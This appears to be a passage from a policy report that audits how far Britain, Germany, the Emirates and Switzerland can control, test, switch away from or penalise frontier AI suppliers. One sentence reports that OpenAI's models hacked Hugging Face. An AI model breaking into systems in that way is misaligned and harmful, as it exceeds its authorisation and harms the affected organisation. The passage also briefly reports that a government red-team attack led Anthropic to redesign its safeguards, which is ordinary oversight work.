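GDS's next project with Anthropic, GOV.UK Companion, may be harder to leave. The agent will guide people through official processes, starting with job seekers, and will remember earlier conversations. Anthropic says its engineers are working alongside GDS staff so that the government can maintain the system independently. If that works, Britain will be able to run the software around Claude without help but will still need Claude or a replacement.

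DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), the tender notice for this project, estimated the contract's value at £0. The contract ran from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. A state that pays nothing for a supplier's work cannot withhold payment if it is unsafe, so it loses the mildest penalty a customer has. The government may pay for its use of Claude separately, through Amazon, so an auditor should ask for that contract too.

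#### The Cabinet Office's tools

Computer Weekly reported on 5 November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, rely on American models. The government withheld its plans for keeping the tools running if a model became unavailable. Four months earlier, after Fable was withdrawn in June, a Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

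The count shows how little the department's suppliers vary, but not how much work would stop if developers withdrew their models. One of the ten tools might handle most of the department's correspondence while another has a dozen users. The developer of an American model also may not be able to withdraw it, since a tool may run on a downloaded open-weight model such as Meta's Llama.

The government may have good reason to withhold the plans, since they could show an attacker which systems are weakest. It could still publish the date of the last drill, how long the switch took and how many tools passed. Without those figures, nobody outside government can tell whether it has a good plan or none at all. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* makes a similar complaint about public-sector AI in general, that outsiders cannot see how the systems store and process people's data.

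#### What Britain has changed

The best British evidence of a general change comes from AISI. In September 2025 Anthropic said that an attack found by British and American government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. The testers gave the company information it had its own reasons to want, as with OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent. There is no public evidence that GDS, as a customer, has obtained any general change.

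There is no public record of Britain penalising a frontier developer over safety. On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what duties developers had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan described the government's response, which included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also said that the government might strengthen its cybersecurity rules for increasingly autonomous AI. The statement included no new duty on developers to report incidents and no change to what the government buys or on what terms.

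The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge had warned a year earlier that a state with access to AI but no power to enforce its terms is vulnerable. The warning applies more to Britain's agreements with developers than to GOV.UK Chat, which GDS can at least test and switch off.

#### Who oversees whom

Until July 2026, DSIT contained both GDS and AISI, the arrangement compared earlier with the Atomic Energy Commission's. The government then broke up the department and, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*, moved GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and AISI to the Cabinet Office. The people who run GOV.UK Chat now work for a different department from the people who test its model, which is an improvement.

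But the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the task of getting the civil service to use more AI. AISI therefore shares a department with the government's main promoter of official AI use, and with the eleven tools. Narayan also holds a post in the business department, which is responsible for growing new industries. AISI's move has not ended the old conflict between safety warnings and official use of AI. Britain also still has no regulator with the power to stop a frontier model.

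The Commons committee also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, so the case doesn't change the answer about independence, but an auditor should ask who else advises both the government and the developer.

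### Germany

SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced OpenAI for Germany with OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2025. The launch was planned for 2026 (SAP, 2025), so an auditor should first find out which offices, if any, are using it. *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026* (Crouse, 2025) describes a subscription for public bodies that includes help with building applications and using agents for work such as managing records. The service will run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. The French venture Bleu has a similar design.

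In its announcement, OpenAI promises to spread the benefits of AI "in line with German values of trust and safety", which is too vague to check. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more specific and promised data privacy, compliance with regulations and resilient operations. German offices could get all of these without any change to how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

Whether a German office can refuse an update depends on agreements among SAP, OpenAI and Microsoft, because SAP can promise only what the other two have promised it. If OpenAI may retire a model with three months' notice, for example, SAP cannot safely guarantee a ministry access to that model for three years. An auditor therefore needs the agreements between the companies as well as the ministry's subscription.

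The hardware may be the most valuable part of the plan for a state worried that the developer might withdraw. SAP intends to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI processors in Germany. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, these would cost roughly $120 million to $200 million. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, needs at least 64 processors, so 4,000 suitable ones could run about 60 copies. If OpenAI withdrew, Germany could have a powerful fallback on machines already in the country, provided that the contract gave public bodies first use of them and somebody had already tested and approved the model. Germany's federal IT centre, ITZBund, also runs KIPITZ, a platform that gives officials access to open-weight models on federal servers.

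Germany's strongest answers come from EU law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which can also demand documents and seek fines. A German minister who wanted to protect a popular service could lobby the Commission but could not overrule it. That makes the regulator more independent of the German operator than any body in Britain is of the British one, although the AI Office has the mixed duties described earlier. These powers do not come from the contract with SAP and would remain if Germany cancelled it.

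### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates can offer a developer much more than a subscription. In May 2025 they agreed with the United States to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI then announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of the campus that G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Abu Dhabi's government also uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in TAMM, its app for public services.

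So far the best-documented changes have been on the Emirati side. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. These conditions may well make the world safer, for instance by making it harder to steal a model's weights or divert the processors. But Washington set them, and they bind the Emirates, not OpenAI.

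OpenAI's reported concession to the Emirates, an Emirati version of ChatGPT, does not address the model's risks. There is no public sign that the Emirates have asked OpenAI for longer testing or stronger safeguards on the model everyone uses.

Like the countries that hosted the mines Vernon studied, the Emirates may have more bargaining power once the campus is running. An auditor should therefore check again then whether the site agreement lets the state inspect how OpenAI uses the machines. But the Emirates' position is weaker than a mining country's, because the campus needs new American processors every few years and the United States can stop licensing their export.

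The Emirates could cope with OpenAI's departure better than many countries because a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trains its own open-weight models, called Falcon, though these are much weaker than frontier models. The auditor would also need to know who may use the campus's processors if OpenAI stops operating there.

The Emirati government is not independent of OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and MGX, an OpenAI shareholder. Abu Dhabi also made him chairman of its AI policy council when it created the council in January 2024. A decision to penalise OpenAI would therefore involve someone with an interest in its share price, its data centre and its public contracts.

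### Switzerland

Switzerland is the comparison case because its model, Apertus, has no outside developer to influence. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, along with the training code, the methods for assembling the data, and copies of the model saved during training. Apertus is only a model, so each office that uses it has to build and run its own service.

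On most practical questions, a Swiss office is better off with the release than it could be under any licence. Its staff can examine how the team trained the model, keep one version for ten years, or undo an update by loading the old file. The office can run the model for as long as it has machines and people to look after it. The model would still need maintenance, because the team advised users at release to check every six months for a filter that removes personal data people have asked to have deleted. An office that froze everything could end up repeating that data.

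Apertus has had no documented effect on how frontier developers train or test their models. Switzerland has no contract through which to ask for changes, and it cannot threaten to replace Claude with Apertus for demanding work, because Apertus is much weaker. But Apertus does show the public what training involves, which GOV.UK Chat cannot do. If a developer told a regulator that documenting its training data was impossible, the Swiss team could explain how it had done so and what the work cost. That would be a yardstick in Roosevelt's sense, though only for a much smaller model.

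Public training also creates a regulatory problem that the licensed services mostly avoid. If Apertus broke a safety rule, one public body would have to act against another, and Konisky and Teodoro found more violations and fewer fines in that situation. Switzerland has an independent data protection commissioner, but in February 2025 its government was only starting to prepare AI legislation, with a draft due by the end of 2026. A Swiss ministry that also buys a commercial model should audit that contract separately, because owning Apertus gives it no rights over Claude or ChatGPT.

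### The answers side by side

In the table, "not public" means the government has withheld the answer. "Open" means an auditor would still have to ask for the contract or the test record.

| | Britain | Germany | Emirates | Switzerland (Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General change at the state's request | Yes, to safeguards, after AISI's tests; none traced to GOV.UK Chat | None documented | None documented; a local version reported | No outside developer to ask |
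| Sight of test results and incidents | AISI tests models by consent | EU's AI Office can demand them; open for German offices | Open | Training methods published |
| Power to refuse or reverse an update | For a time, in the GOV.UK Chat pilot | Open | Open | Yes |
| Time it can run without the developer | Not public for the Cabinet Office's tools; open for GOV.UK Chat | Open | Open | No limit, with machines and staff |
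| Penalty used | None documented | None documented; EU can fine | None documented | Does not apply |
| Regulator independent of the operator | No frontier regulator; AISI shares a department with the promoter of official AI use | Largely, through the EU | No | Partly; the developer is public |

An auditor should not add the answers up into a single score. Switzerland would score well on control, but it has no influence over the models that worry people most. Britain has probably done more than the other three countries to improve those models, but it did so through AISI's tests rather than as a customer.

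### Crediting the right cause

Governments like to claim that a partnership made AI safer, and developers have a commercial reason to agree. Suppose a German auditor notices that OpenAI published more about its safety tests in 2026 than in 2024. The increase could be due to the AI Act rather than OpenAI's service with SAP, which was announced in September 2025. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply seven weeks before that announcement, on 2 August 2025, and they cover OpenAI whether or not a German ministry buys its services.

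The auditor can start by putting the change on a timeline with every request, new law, rival's announcement and public protest. A request made after the developer had announced the change did not cause it. If the change reached only countries with a particular law, that law is the most likely cause. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days of a boycott and a letter from employees, so public pressure was the obvious explanation, even though the change appeared in a government contract.

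A comparison with a developer that does not supply the state can expose an exaggerated claim. Suppose the state's supplier tested new models for four weeks before the contract and for eight weeks a year later. Over the same year, a rival with no government customers went from four weeks to seven. Whatever affected both companies probably accounts for three of the supplier's four extra weeks. The contract might account for the remaining one:

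(8 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 1 week

Even that figure could be too low or too high. If the rival lengthened its tests to keep up with the supplier, the contract caused more than one week of extra testing. If the state chose the supplier because it was already planning longer tests, the contract caused less than a week, and the supplier's plans from before the tender would show this. With so few frontier developers to compare, the figure can help check exaggerated claims about the contract's effect, but it cannot measure that effect precisely.

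An official may also ask for a change in a private meeting and get it, leaving no public trace of the government's influence. A government can make its claims easier to check by keeping a register of safety requests. Each entry would give the date, the change requested, the developer's reply and whether the change reached all customers. An auditor could read the confidential entries and publish the totals. If the register shows forty requests for a friendlier tone and none for longer testing, the government has not been trying to use its leverage over safety.

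Anthropic's latest pause would be a good test of such a register. In Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026), a written exchange in the British Parliament, the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister Chris Elmore replied on 3 December that Britain was closely monitoring frontier AI and that AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment. He did not say that Britain had any part in the pause, but this is weak evidence that it had none, since Reed had asked only about talks with the United States.

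An auditor could credit GOV.UK Chat with part of the delay only if there were a British request before Anthropic's decision and some sign that the company feared losing the contract. If AISI's test results had persuaded Anthropic to wait, the testers would deserve the credit.
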